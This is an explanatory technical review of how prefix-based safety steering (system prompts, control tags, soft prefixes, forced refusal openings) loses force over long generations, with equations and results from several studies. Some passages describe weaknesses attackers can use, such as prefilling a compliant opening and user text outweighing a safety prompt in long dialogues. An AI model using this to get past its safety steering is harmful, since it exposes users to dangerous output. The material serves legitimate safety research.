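# How durable prefix-based safety steering is over long generations

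## What prefix-based safety steering is and how it can fail over length

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Prefix-based safety steering sets the start of the text so that a safe continuation becomes more likely. This prefix may be a tag, a line of instructions, a set of learned vectors or the opening words of the reply. Developers can also make a model safer by changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Prefix-based steering usually takes few resources, because one model can serve many purposes with a different prefix for each.

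A prefix stays where it is while the text after it grows. Steering that works for a fifty-word answer may not work for a long story or for the fortieth message of a conversation.

### How a language model writes

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens as the product of these steps:

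$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before token *i*. The prefix comes first in $x_{<i}$, but the formula gives it no special status. Every token the model generates is also added to $x_{<i}$, including the occasional bad one sampled by chance.

Most current models are transformers, a network design in which each token draws on earlier ones through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, defines attention as a weighted sum. The network computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. The better the query matches a token's key, the more weight that token's value gets. A function called softmax turns the match scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the weights always add up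 to one.

If three earlier tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, even though the first token's score is still 2. The share of attention on a fixed-length prefix falls in the same way as the text grows, which is called attention dilution.

Attention weight does not directly measure influence. A model has many attention heads in many layers, each with its own weights, and Xiang (2026) warns in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that some tokens attract a lot of attention while carrying nothing specific to the prompt. The content of a prefix can also spread indirectly, when one token picks it up through attention and later tokens get it from that token.

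### Forms of early steering

A control tag is a label that developers put in front of training texts so that the model learns what kind of text follows it. Keskar and colleagues trained their model, CTRL, on labelled text from many sources. Given the opening "A knife", it continues with a scream and a spider if the tag is Horror, and with a satisfied customer's account of a kitchen tool if the tag is Reviews. A safety version can use just two tags, one for good text and one for bad. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits that version to Korbak and colleagues in 2023.

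Ordinary words can also serve as a prefix. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, put "Very nontoxic:" in front of the text and call such a phrase a hard prefix. A soft prefix uses learned vectors instead of words. This is possible because the network converts every token into vectors, and those vectors don't have to match a real word. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, leave the model's weights unchanged and train only the prefix, which later tokens can attend to as if it consisted of "virtual tokens". In their example, the prefix steers a model to turn the table entry "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." Li and Liang learn vectors for every layer of the network. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes a simpler variant that places them only at the input. Training can start from the vectors of a written instruction and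 then adjust them.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys a chatbot places before the user's first message. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Always reply in French." A safety prompt might forbid advice on drug doses.

Steering can also begin after the user's message, with the first words of the reply. The operator writes this forced opening and lets the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. One opening that *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests is "I cannot comply with that request because...". An attacker with the same access can instead write "Sure, here's a detailed guide," an example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024).

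Developers train the model to begin its responses to harmful requests with phrases like "I cannot" or "I apologize", without anyone inserting them at the time of use. The rest of the refusal follows from that opening. Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for cases where the training changes little beyond those first tokens.

In a multi-turn conversation, the position of a prefix matters. Each message puts the system prompt further from the current reply. A refusal opening comes immediately before the text it steers, but it has to appear again in each reply.

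### Decay, override and loss of fluency

Decay occurs when a prefix loses influence only because the text gets longer. A model given the prefix "Very positive:" might begin a cheerful story that turns neutral by the third page, without any reason in the plot. One possible cause is attention dilution, in which the model attends less to the prefix as the text grows. Another is that sampling occasionally produces a token that fits the prefix badly, and that token stays in the text the model continues from.

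Override happens when later text pushes the other way. Castillo and colleagues explain it with a simplified model whose training data come from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. No label gives the source, so the model has to infer it from the context *c* before it can predict the next token *v*:

$$P(v\mid c)=P(\text{Wikipedia}\mid c)\,P(v\mid \text{Wikipedia},c)+P(\text{Reddit}\mid c)\,P(v\mid \text{Reddit},c)$$

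The prediction is a weighted average of the predictions for Wikipedia text and Reddit text. Each source's weight is its probability given the text so far, so whoever writes that text controls the weights.

The same reasoning applies to safe and unsafe text. Suppose a prefix sets the odds at nine to one in favour of safe text, and a user then writes four sentences, each twice as likely in unsafe text as in safe text. The odds become nine to sixteen, and the probability of safe text falls from 90% to 36%. These numbers are invented, and real models may not update so neatly. The prefix still counts for as much as it did before, but the user's sentences now outweigh it. Sentences that are equally likely in both kinds of text would not change the odds, however many there were. The formula therefore explains override but not decay, which needs some further cause.

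An obvious remedy for either problem is a stronger prefix, and here the third failure, loss of fluency, comes in. An engineer can raise the attention scores of the prefix tokens. Because the weights add up to one, this takes attention away from everything else, including the user's question and the sentence in progress. Another option is to run the model both with and without the prefix and exaggerate the difference. Yang and colleagues give the general form:

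$$P(x_t)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prefix}}(x_t)^{\lambda}\cdot P_{\text{plain}}(x_t)^{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 the prefix has its ordinary effect. At λ = 3, a word that the prefix makes twice as likely gets eight times the weight it would have without the prefix, whether or not it suits the sentence, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The text may become repetitive or stilted, or show what Xiang calls instruction echo, where the output talks about the instruction instead of simply following it. Durability alone is easy to achieve, since a model that only repeats "no" is steady but useless.

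### Three kinds of length

When people say that steering fails over length, they may mean response length, context length or dialogue length. Response length is the number of tokens the model has written in the current reply, including any reasoning before the answer. Context length is the amount of text before that reply, such as a pasted contract, search results or earlier messages. Dialogue length is the number of exchanges. Li and colleagues call one utterance a turn, and a pair of utterances, one from each side, a round.

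A system prompt may be followed by 2,000 tokens of text from the model, the user, or both, and its influence on that text depends on who wrote it. If the model wrote a 2,000-token essay, it did so under the prefix's influence, so the essay mostly agrees with the prefix. If the user supplied a 2,000-token document for the model to answer briefly, the document may be neutral or hostile to the prefix. In a conversation of ten 200-token messages, each user message is another chance to pull the model off course.

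Li and colleagues treat this as a problem specific to chatbots, because a user can introduce text unlike anything the model would have written, while a model continuing its own writing isn't interrupted this way. A prefix that holds through a long essay has resisted decay, but the essay doesn't test whether it would resist override.

### "Answer only in French"

Suppose a chatbot's system prompt says "answer only in French", an instruction Xiang also uses. A user asks in English for a story about a ship, and the model writes 500 tokens of French. Why is token 501 also French?

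Attention to the instruction may still be changing the model's predictions. This is direct influence. Or the instruction may have determined only the first few words, and the story has stayed in French since then because French sentences usually continue in French. This is influence through the text. The text looks the same in both cases. Xiang calls the generated text, which anyone can inspect, the exterior. The interior is the model's internal state, which readers can't judge from the text.

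An experiment can separate the instruction's direct influence from its influence through the text. It keeps the 500 French tokens fixed, changes the instruction to "answer only in Spanish", and compares the predictions for token 501 under the two instructions. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference is direct influence, including influence relayed inside the network. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this design on a smaller scale in *Beyond the Opening*. They replace only the first word of a model's reasoning, keep the words after it fixed, and let the model continue. A second experiment keeps the French instruction but replaces the story with an English translation. If the model returns to French, direct influence is strong enough to work without help from the text.

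Now the user interrupts in English: "Wait, who is the captain again?" The newest text is English, and people generally answer in the language of the question. If the instruction still has direct influence, it can tip the first word of the reply towards French. Otherwise, only the earlier story makes French more likely, while the new question makes English more likely. If the first word is English, each English word makes another one more likely, and the process that kept the story in French for 500 tokens now keeps the conversation in English.

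Every French word in a conversation shows the model which language to use, but many safety rules leave little or no such trace in the text. For example, 500 tokens of friendly talk about gardening give no hint that the system prompt forbids instructions for making poison. If the user then asks for those instructions, the prompt can help only by influencing the model directly, rather than through the earlier text, and the other defence is the model's safety training.

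### Measures

*Attribute accuracy* is the share of generated texts in which a classifier, a separate model trained to detect the attribute, finds the intended one. Yang and colleagues use classifiers trained on Yelp reviews for sentiment and on news articles for topic. Giving a whole text a single label can hide a decline in its second half. Some instructions can be checked with a short program instead. For example, Li and colleagues use a language detector that returns the probability that a reply is in French.

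A *toxicity score* rates how offensive a text is. Yang and colleagues use the average score from Google's Perspective API. Lower scores are better, but politely worded instructions for making poison would also score low.

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

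A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text tends to have low perplexity, but so does text that repeats itself endlessly, which is why researchers often also measure *distinct n-grams* (n-grams are runs of *n* tokens). This measure, Dist-n, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Long texts reuse common words, which lowers Dist-n even when the writing is good, so the comparison is fair only between texts of similar length.

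*Refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. A high rate is desirable on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it indicates over-refusal, which *ALIGNBEAM* tracks for its forced opening. Some evaluators identify refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, and others ask another model to judge. A phrase search can count a reply as a refusal because it begins with "I cannot", even if it then complies. This is a serious flaw when studying what happens after the opening.

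*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Qi and colleagues call this share the "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack. They test on 330 harmful instructions and use GPT-4 to judge the answers.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the next token *v*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

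KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If a safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the model it came from has those probabilities reversed, the divergence is about 1.76. Qi and colleagues feed the same request and partial reply to both models and compute this value at each position. *SAVeR²* (2026) averages it over a dataset in the same way. The resulting curve shows how far into a reply safety training still alters the predictions. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so Liu and colleagues use the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Both divergences measure only how much the predictions differ, so judging whether the altered predictions are safer requires the refusal and attack figures.

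## Attribute prefixes in generated texts of 64 to 512 tokens

The simplest way to test whether steering decays is to have a model continue a short opening on its own, with no user to push it off course. Yang and colleagues ran this test with prefixes for sentiment, topic and non-toxic language. Most earlier evaluations had stopped at 20 to 50 tokens, while theirs went up to 512, about a page of English. Control over sentiment and topic usually weakened as the text grew longer. Toxicity, the one safety measure, stayed nearly level in eight of the nine combinations of prefix method and model.

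### Earlier attempts at lasting control

A CTRL-style control code tells a model which kind of text to imitate. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) argue that such codes are less useful for keeping out unwanted content such as toxicity. Their system runs a small guide model twice at every step, once with a code for the wanted kind of text and once with a code for the unwanted kind. It then raises the probability that a larger model will choose words that fit the wanted code better. A guide with 345 million parameters made GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, much less toxic without making its writing worse. Li and Liang then showed that a soft prefix could match full retraining on some tasks while training only 0.1% of the parameters.

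Zou, Yin and colleagues reported fading control soon afterwards. *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting* (2021) describes a "run-away" problem, in which text becomes less relevant as it gets further from its prompt. In one example, their Chinese model's answer to a question about which moment it would like to live in forever began with a long-distance relationship and ended in an orphanage. They addressed the problem by generating several continuations and favouring the ones from which the model could best predict the original question.

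Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) measured a related problem in *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*. They told GPT-2 Large to use certain words in a 32-token text. It used 72.2% of them with no preceding text, and 57.0% when it also had to continue a three-sentence passage. In their method, a second copy of the model reads the instruction and supplies it again at each step, in a form that works equally well at any distance. The model then used 98.4% of the words without the passage and 96.9% with it, though for single sentences the share still fell from 93.0% to 81.0%.

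In *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead attached a small network that uses the instruction at every token and adds its own scores to the model's. Its coverage fell from 93.1% to 91.8% when context was added, while ChatGPT's fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. However, human raters gave ChatGPT's text a higher fluency score, 8.8 against 6.4. Both remedies need extra training, which Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

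### Three ways to use a prefix

The methods that Yang and colleagues compare differ in what they do with the predictions of a model that has a prefix in front of its text. In direct conditioning, those predictions are the output. If *a* is the wanted attribute and $P_a$ the model's prediction with the matching prefix, then

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=P_a(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Contrastive decoding, described in the introduction, runs the model with and without the prefix and scales the difference in its predictions by a strength λ. A negative λ steers the text away from the prefix. PREADD, one of the methods in the comparison, detoxifies text this way, using a prefix that announces a toxic text. At λ = −1, any word that this prefix would make twice as likely becomes half as likely instead.

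Bayesian reweighting uses prefixed models as a classifier. For each candidate word, it asks how probable the attribute would be if that word came next:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

$$P(a\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\prod_{j=T}^{t}P_a(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{\prod_{j=T}^{t}P_a(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\prod_{j=T}^{t}P_{\bar a}(x_j\mid x_{<j})}$$

Here *T* is the position of the first generated token and $\bar a$ is the opposite attribute. If a candidate makes the text three times as likely under "positive" as under "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.75. The exponent ω sets the strength. At ω = 2, that candidate gets nine times the boost of one for which that probability is 0.25.

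GeDi is a Bayesian method, and Krause and colleagues divide its log-probabilities by the length of the text so far, which they found more robust. With the other settings fixed, each new word then shifts the classifier less as the text grows, so a Bayesian method can weaken over length for a reason unrelated to attention. *Air-Decoding* (2023) reshapes the prefixed distributions before comparing them. Without this step, fluency falls as control gets stronger, a failure known as attribute collapse.

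### What happened as the texts grew

Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, for sentiment and topic. They used the words "Very positive:" and "Very negative:" as prefixes for sentiment, and soft prefixes 20 vectors long for topic. The model continued short openings from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), such as "The chicken" and "In summary". For sentiment, it generated 100 continuations for each of 15 openings, and a classifier judged whether each text had the intended attribute.

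The table gives the percentage that did, before any repair. "Contrastive Prefixes" trains the prefixes for opposite attributes together. FreeCtrl changes activations inside the network instead of using a prefix.

| Task and method | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, Air-Decoding | 96.23 | 92.10 | 87.00 | 84.48 | 81.18 |
| Topic, Contrastive Prefixes | 88.68 | 83.25 | 77.28 | 73.68 | 69.15 |
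| Topic, direct conditioning | 70.83 | 72.78 | 71.25 | 71.08 | 70.33 |
| Topic, FreeCtrl | 74.43 | 68.10 | 63.98 | 62.45 | 62.95 |
| Sentiment, Air-Decoding | 96.07 | 93.73 | 94.00 | 91.33 | 89.07 |
| Sentiment, Contrastive Prefixes | 83.73 | 84.80 | 82.53 | 81.87 | 79.07 |
| Sentiment, direct conditioning | 67.53 | 70.93 | 68.13 | 67.53 | 64.60 |
| Sentiment, FreeCtrl | 94.80 | 94.67 | 97.60 | 97.93 | 98.47 |

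The two stronger prefix methods lost 15 to 20 points on topic and 5 to 7 on sentiment. Direct conditioning hardly changed on topic. FreeCtrl, which uses no prefix, lost more than 11 points on topic, so some of the topic decline may come from text length itself. A long story has more chances to drift off topic and may be harder to classify.

Yang and colleagues also split Air-Decoding's outputs in half and judged each half separately, which is better evidence of decay because the two halves are equally long. In 256-token texts, 94.33% of first halves and 91.83% of second halves had the intended sentiment. In 512-token texts, the figures were 92.47% and 74.93%. For topic, the second-half figure fell from 86.05% in 256-token texts to 74.90% in 512-token texts. Judging each text as a whole hid much of this decline, since 89.07% of 512-token texts were still labeled with the intended sentiment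 although a quarter of the second halves lacked it.

These second halves followed 256 tokens that mostly had the right sentiment, so the prefix could influence them through that earlier text. That influence wasn't enough to keep the sentiment right in all of them.

### Why the prefix's share of attention falls

Yang and colleagues blame attention dilution. Let $z_i$ be the attention score of position *i*, $l_{\text{pre}}$ the length of the prefix and *l* the total length, including the prompt and everything generated. The prefix's share of attention is

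$$A_P=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l_{\text{pre}}}e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{l}e^{z_i}}$$

Now assume that the scores follow the same distribution at every position, so that no position has an advantage. Each position then gets an expected share of 1/*l*, and the prefix gets

$$\mathbb{E}[A_P]=\frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

A 20-token prefix would have 20% of the attention at a total length of 100 tokens and 2% at 1,000.

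Real models spread their attention very unevenly. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that in Dream-7B, a model that refines a whole text over several passes, attention to earlier text falls quickly with distance but has sharp spikes, the largest holding 25% of that attention. Xiang, who measures how a prompt fades in a model's hidden states, notes that trained models often concentrate attention on the first token.

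A weaker assumption gives the same rate of decline. Suppose the average of $e^{z}$ over the prefix is never more than *C* times its average over the rest of the text. Then

$$A_P\;\le\;\frac{C\,l_{\text{pre}}}{C\,l_{\text{pre}}+(l-l_{\text{pre}})}$$

For any fixed *C*, this limit eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*l*, but the text may need to be very long before it does. If a three-token prefix includes a very attractive first token and *C* is 100, the limit at 500 tokens is still 38%.

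In GPT-2 Medium, measured attention to the prefix closely followed *C*/(*t* + *D*), where *t* is the number of tokens generated and *C* and *D* are fitted constants. This is good evidence that dilution happens, but weaker evidence that it causes the loss of control. By the simple formula, a 20-token topic prefix's share of attention would fall from about 23% to under 4% between 64 and 512 generated tokens. But Air-Decoding's topic accuracy fell only from 96% to 81% over that range, and accuracy under direct conditioning barely changed.

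### A correction that grows with length

The repair, LaPA², adds a bonus of $\alpha\log(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to the attention score of every prefix token, in every layer and head. It needs no training. Because softmax raises *e* to each score, the bonus multiplies each prefix token's raw weight by $(l/l_{\text{pre}})^{\alpha}$. Writing *r* for $l/l_{\text{pre}}$ and again assuming equal scores, the prefix's share becomes

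$$A'_P=\frac{r^{\alpha}}{r^{\alpha}+r-1}$$

What happens in a very long text depends on α:

- If α is between 0 and 1, *r* outgrows $r^{\alpha}$. The share still falls towards zero, but only in proportion to $l^{\alpha-1}$.
- If α is 1, the share is *r*/(2*r* − 1), which settles at one half.
- If α is above 1, $r^{\alpha}$ outgrows *r*, and the share approaches 100%.

For the 20-token prefix, the formula gives these shares:

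| Total length | No correction | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 20% | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 1,000 tokens | 2% | 13% | 51% | 98% |

The correction slows the decline but also makes the prefix stronger from the start, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it has eliminated the decline. With α = 1/2, Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 89.07% to 94.27%, and its loss between 64 and 512 tokens shrank from 7.0 points to 3.4. Topic accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 81.18% to 84.08%, but the loss between 64 and 512 tokens shrank only from 15.1 points to 12.4.

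A second component of LaPA² accounts for much of Air-Decoding's gain. It gives the same kind of bonus to the user's opening words, in the copy of the model without a prefix, to keep the text on its subject. At 256 tokens, boosting the prefix alone raised sentiment accuracy from 94.00% to 95.40%, and boosting the opening words as well raised it to 98.07%. The same two steps added 0.43 and 1.70 points to topic accuracy. With direct conditioning, the prefix boost alone raised sentiment accuracy from 68.13% to 76.87%, but the second boost slightly lowered it.

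Yang and colleagues also tried a bonus that stays the same at every length. At 256 tokens, it gave lower accuracy than the growing bonus for Air-Decoding (95.40% against 98.07%) but higher accuracy for direct conditioning (79.13% against 76.87%), with somewhat worse perplexity. The evidence for a growing bonus is therefore mixed, at least at this length. For Air-Decoding, the wording of the prefix mattered more than either bonus. Accuracy without a bonus was 94.00% with "Very positive:", 86.47% with "Positive:" and 78.47% with "A positive text:".

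### Toxicity did not follow the same pattern

Yang and colleagues tested detoxification on larger models: LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia with 12 billion. Each model generated 20 continuations for each of 203 openings chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text. The methods tested were the plain prefix "Very nontoxic:", PREADD, and Palette, which combines the model's predictions under several prompts. The table gives average toxicity scores from the Perspective API (lower is better).

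| Method | Model | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very nontoxic:" | LLaMA-2 7B | 39.29 | 37.55 | 35.82 |
| "Very nontoxic:" | Pythia 12B | 44.09 | 42.94 | 39.54 |
| "Very nontoxic:" | LLaMA-2 13B | 38.17 | 36.52 | 33.70 |
| PREADD | LLaMA-2 7B | 29.72 | 27.96 | 27.32 |
| PREADD | Pythia 12B | 36.23 | 36.63 | 35.62 |
| PREADD | LLaMA-2 13B | 34.80 | 33.34 | 32.61 |
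| Palette | LLaMA-2 7B | 42.86 | 41.19 | 38.69 |
| Palette | Pythia 12B | 22.04 | 43.14 | 40.08 |
| Palette | LLaMA-2 13B | 43.26 | 41.81 | 38.84 |

On toxicity, the task closest to safety, eight of the nine combinations changed by less than two points as the texts got longer, and seven of those eight became slightly less toxic. Attention to the prefix fell steadily in LLaMA-2 7B, both with "Very nontoxic:" and with PREADD, but toxicity did not go up.

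This result doesn't prove that the prefix kept its influence. The comparison has no scores for the same models without steering, so nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the prefix at any length. The texts also begin with provocative openings and may become milder on their own as they continue, which could hide a decline in the prefix's influence.

The exception is Palette on Pythia, whose toxicity nearly doubled. Given the quality of the text, this looks less like simple decay. At 64 tokens its perplexity was 132.78, which suggests the text was so odd that its low toxicity means little. By 512 tokens perplexity had dropped to 8.64, and only 12% of three-word sequences were distinct. DATG, which doesn't use a prefix, also did badly on Pythia. Its toxicity rose from 19.96 to 42.88, and its text was even more repetitive. The correction made Palette less toxic at every length, but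 toxicity still rose by 21 points, which suggests that dilution was not the main cause.

For the prefix "Very nontoxic:" on LLaMA-2 7B, the correction lowered toxicity by 2.12 points at 64 tokens and 1.73 at 512. If dilution were driving toxicity, the correction should help more in longer texts. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested a constant attention bonus for instructions on the newer Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The bonus didn't help with toxicity. The success rate was 64% with the instruction alone and 62% with the bonus, a difference well within the margin of error.

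Boosting the user's opening words made detoxification worse. At 256 tokens, PREADD on LLaMA-2 7B had a toxicity of 28.16 without correction and 27.05 with the prefix boost. Adding a second boost, for the user's opening words, raised toxicity to 35.23 and increased perplexity from 8.96 to 74.69. Air-Decoding's toxicity rose from 23.14 to 26.08. The method strengthens whatever words it is applied to, and these openings were toxic. Yang and colleagues switched the second boost off for detoxification but have no automatic rule for deciding when to use it. A developer who wants to keep a chatbot focused on the user's request would face the same problem when the request is harmful.

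### What stronger control costs

Yang and colleagues describe the increase in perplexity as moderate for sentiment and topic. For Air-Decoding on sentiment at 512 tokens, perplexity rose 55%, from 21.74 to 33.67. The increase could be much larger in detoxification. With the prefix "Very nontoxic:" on LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity at 512 tokens more than doubled, from 12.77 to 32.56, while toxicity improved by 1.73 points.

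For Air-Decoding, the increase in perplexity comes almost entirely from boosting the opening words. Boosting the prefix alone left perplexity at about 22. For direct conditioning, the prefix boost alone raised perplexity from 25.14 to 36.80. Faster-growing bonuses did much worse. One that grows in proportion to length raised Air-Decoding's perplexity to 377 and reduced its accuracy.

The correction reduced fluency less in human ratings than in perplexity scores. Three annotators rated 100 samples for each of the sentiment and topic tasks and found fluency about the same with and without the correction. GPT-4o's ratings of the detoxified texts were similar. However, a text with a lower toxicity score can be incoherent. For example, given an opening that describes a man as "a total babe", Pythia with the correction wrote about an unlit fuse that doesn't irritate the eyes and ended by recommending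 it for dry skin and acne.

Low perplexity can also be a bad sign, as Carlsson and colleagues warn, because a scoring model easily predicts a phrase that the text has already repeated many times. On topic control at 512 tokens, the correction lowered the perplexity of direct conditioning from 12.51 to 9.23, but the share of distinct three-word sequences also fell, from 0.56 to 0.37. DATG on Pythia had a perplexity of only 4.88 and a share of 0.04.

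PREADD's results are harder to interpret. With the correction, its perplexity on LLaMA-2 7B fell from 11.34 to 5.99, while the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.35 to 0.39 and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.68. These scores presumably pool many outputs, since a Dist-1 (the share of distinct words) of 0.02 in a single 512-token text would mean about ten different words. They can therefore fail to reflect looping in a few texts, or be affected by phrases that many texts share.

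Neither measure checks whether a reply answers the question. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) adjust attention during generation so that chosen instructions keep a minimum share of it, and report no loss of performance. When Guardieiro and colleagues tested the method with an instruction to sound sad, a high minimum share made the model ignore the question "How do you define art?" and write only about its sadness, though the text was still readable. Their own constant bonus kept the model on the question even at high strength. Split-softmax, a related method for conversations, raises attention to the system prompt.

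### Results on newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and LLaMA-2 and Pythia date from 2023. All three are small and weak by the standards of 2026. Yang and colleagues leave to future work texts above 2,000 tokens and instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

Newer models still have trouble with long-form control. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on writing many numbered sections, some of them under special constraints. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 mostly met the constraints in tasks of 5 to 50 sections. Their success rate dropped on longer tasks, and no model delivered more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections in the 500-section task. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections at 500 than at 200. However, a constraint on one distant section also tests planning and counting, and a model that stops early fails it too, so a general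 instruction such as "be polite" may last longer.

Some control problems do not depend on length. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote story endings with a requested sentiment. A sentiment analyser found little difference between its "positive" and "very positive" endings, and even the negative ones leaned positive.

Changing a model's internal state only around the start of an answer can still affect how the answer ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) changed the internal state of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models only at the last token of the prompt and, in some tests, the next few tokens. After working through a maths problem, the models often still gave the final answer in the format this change favoured. A written instruction also worked well when it asked for a boxed answer, which the models may prefer anyway, but less well when it asked for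 plain text. Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect lasted through the model's internal state or through the words it had already written, and they didn't test longer texts.

*VERS* (2026) instead renews the steering at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. Across 120 mathematical questions, with answers of up to 6,144 tokens, the effect didn't fade. The tokens directly after each break changed strongly, but the traces that earlier edits left in the model's memory had very little effect on later tokens. A prefix isn't renewed, so it can act only through such traces and the text itself.

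## How fast a prompt's influence fades inside the model

The classifiers that Yang and colleagues used evaluate only the finished text, so they can't separate a prefix's direct influence on the model from its influence through the text the model has already written. Xiang separates the two by putting different prompts before the same unrelated, human-written passage. Any difference inside the model must then come from the prompt.

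### The prompt offset

At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Let *x* and *x′* be the two prompts and *c* the shared continuation. At layer *l*, after *t* tokens of the continuation, the prompt offset is the difference between two hidden states:

$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(t\mid x',c)-h_l(t\mid x,c)$$

Here $h_l(t\mid x,c)$ is the hidden state when *c* follows the prompt *x*. An offset of zero would mean that the model is in the same state whichever prompt it read, but *Language Models are Injective* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one. So when a prompt fades, the difference it makes gets smaller, but the information isn't deleted.

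A small difference may be useless if ordinary variation between texts is much larger. Xiang therefore averages the offset over eight continuations for each pair of prompts and compares it with how much the hidden state varies across continuations. In trained models that variation stayed about constant, so how readable the prompt is depends only on the size of the offset, which falls roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$.

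If α is 0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces the offset to $10^{-0.6}$, or about a quarter, of its previous size. Doubling the length reduces it to about two thirds, whether the text grows from 100 tokens to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Most of the loss therefore comes early, and a small remainder lasts a long time.

Xiang measured α on 400 pairs of prompts. Some pairs differed in one word, some were paraphrases or translations of each other, and some were unrelated sentences. The prompts averaged about 26 tokens, and the continuations were Wikipedia passages. The models came from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The table compares trained models with untrained ones of the same design with random weights.

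| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 6, 7 or 8 | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

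Beyond the first few layers, the exponent α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. With an exponent of 0.6, 8% of the offset at 16 tokens remains at 1,024 tokens, compared with 23% for an exponent of 0.35. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence fade faster, perhaps because a trained model finds more relevant material in the recent text. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuation, the exponents in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b dropped by 0.09 to 0.18, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

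How quickly a prompt's influence faded hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last layer measured in trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. If the same holds for instructions, a more forceful prompt starts with more influence but loses it at about the same rate. A longer prompt may retain its influence better, since dilution only becomes severe once the text is much longer than the prompt. Deployed system prompts can run to thousands of tokens, far longer than the single sentences Xiang tested.

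### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually vanish. For a model with *L* layers and a prompt of *P* tokens,

$$\|\Delta_L(t)\|\;\le\;C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The constant $C_L$ depends on the model's weights but not on *P* or *t*. The proof starts at the first layer, where the prompt can affect a token only through the prompt's share of attention, which falls as 1/*t*. Each further layer also averages over earlier tokens already influenced by the prompt, which adds at most one logarithmic factor to the bound. In a long enough text, the 1/*t* decay outweighs all of these factors.

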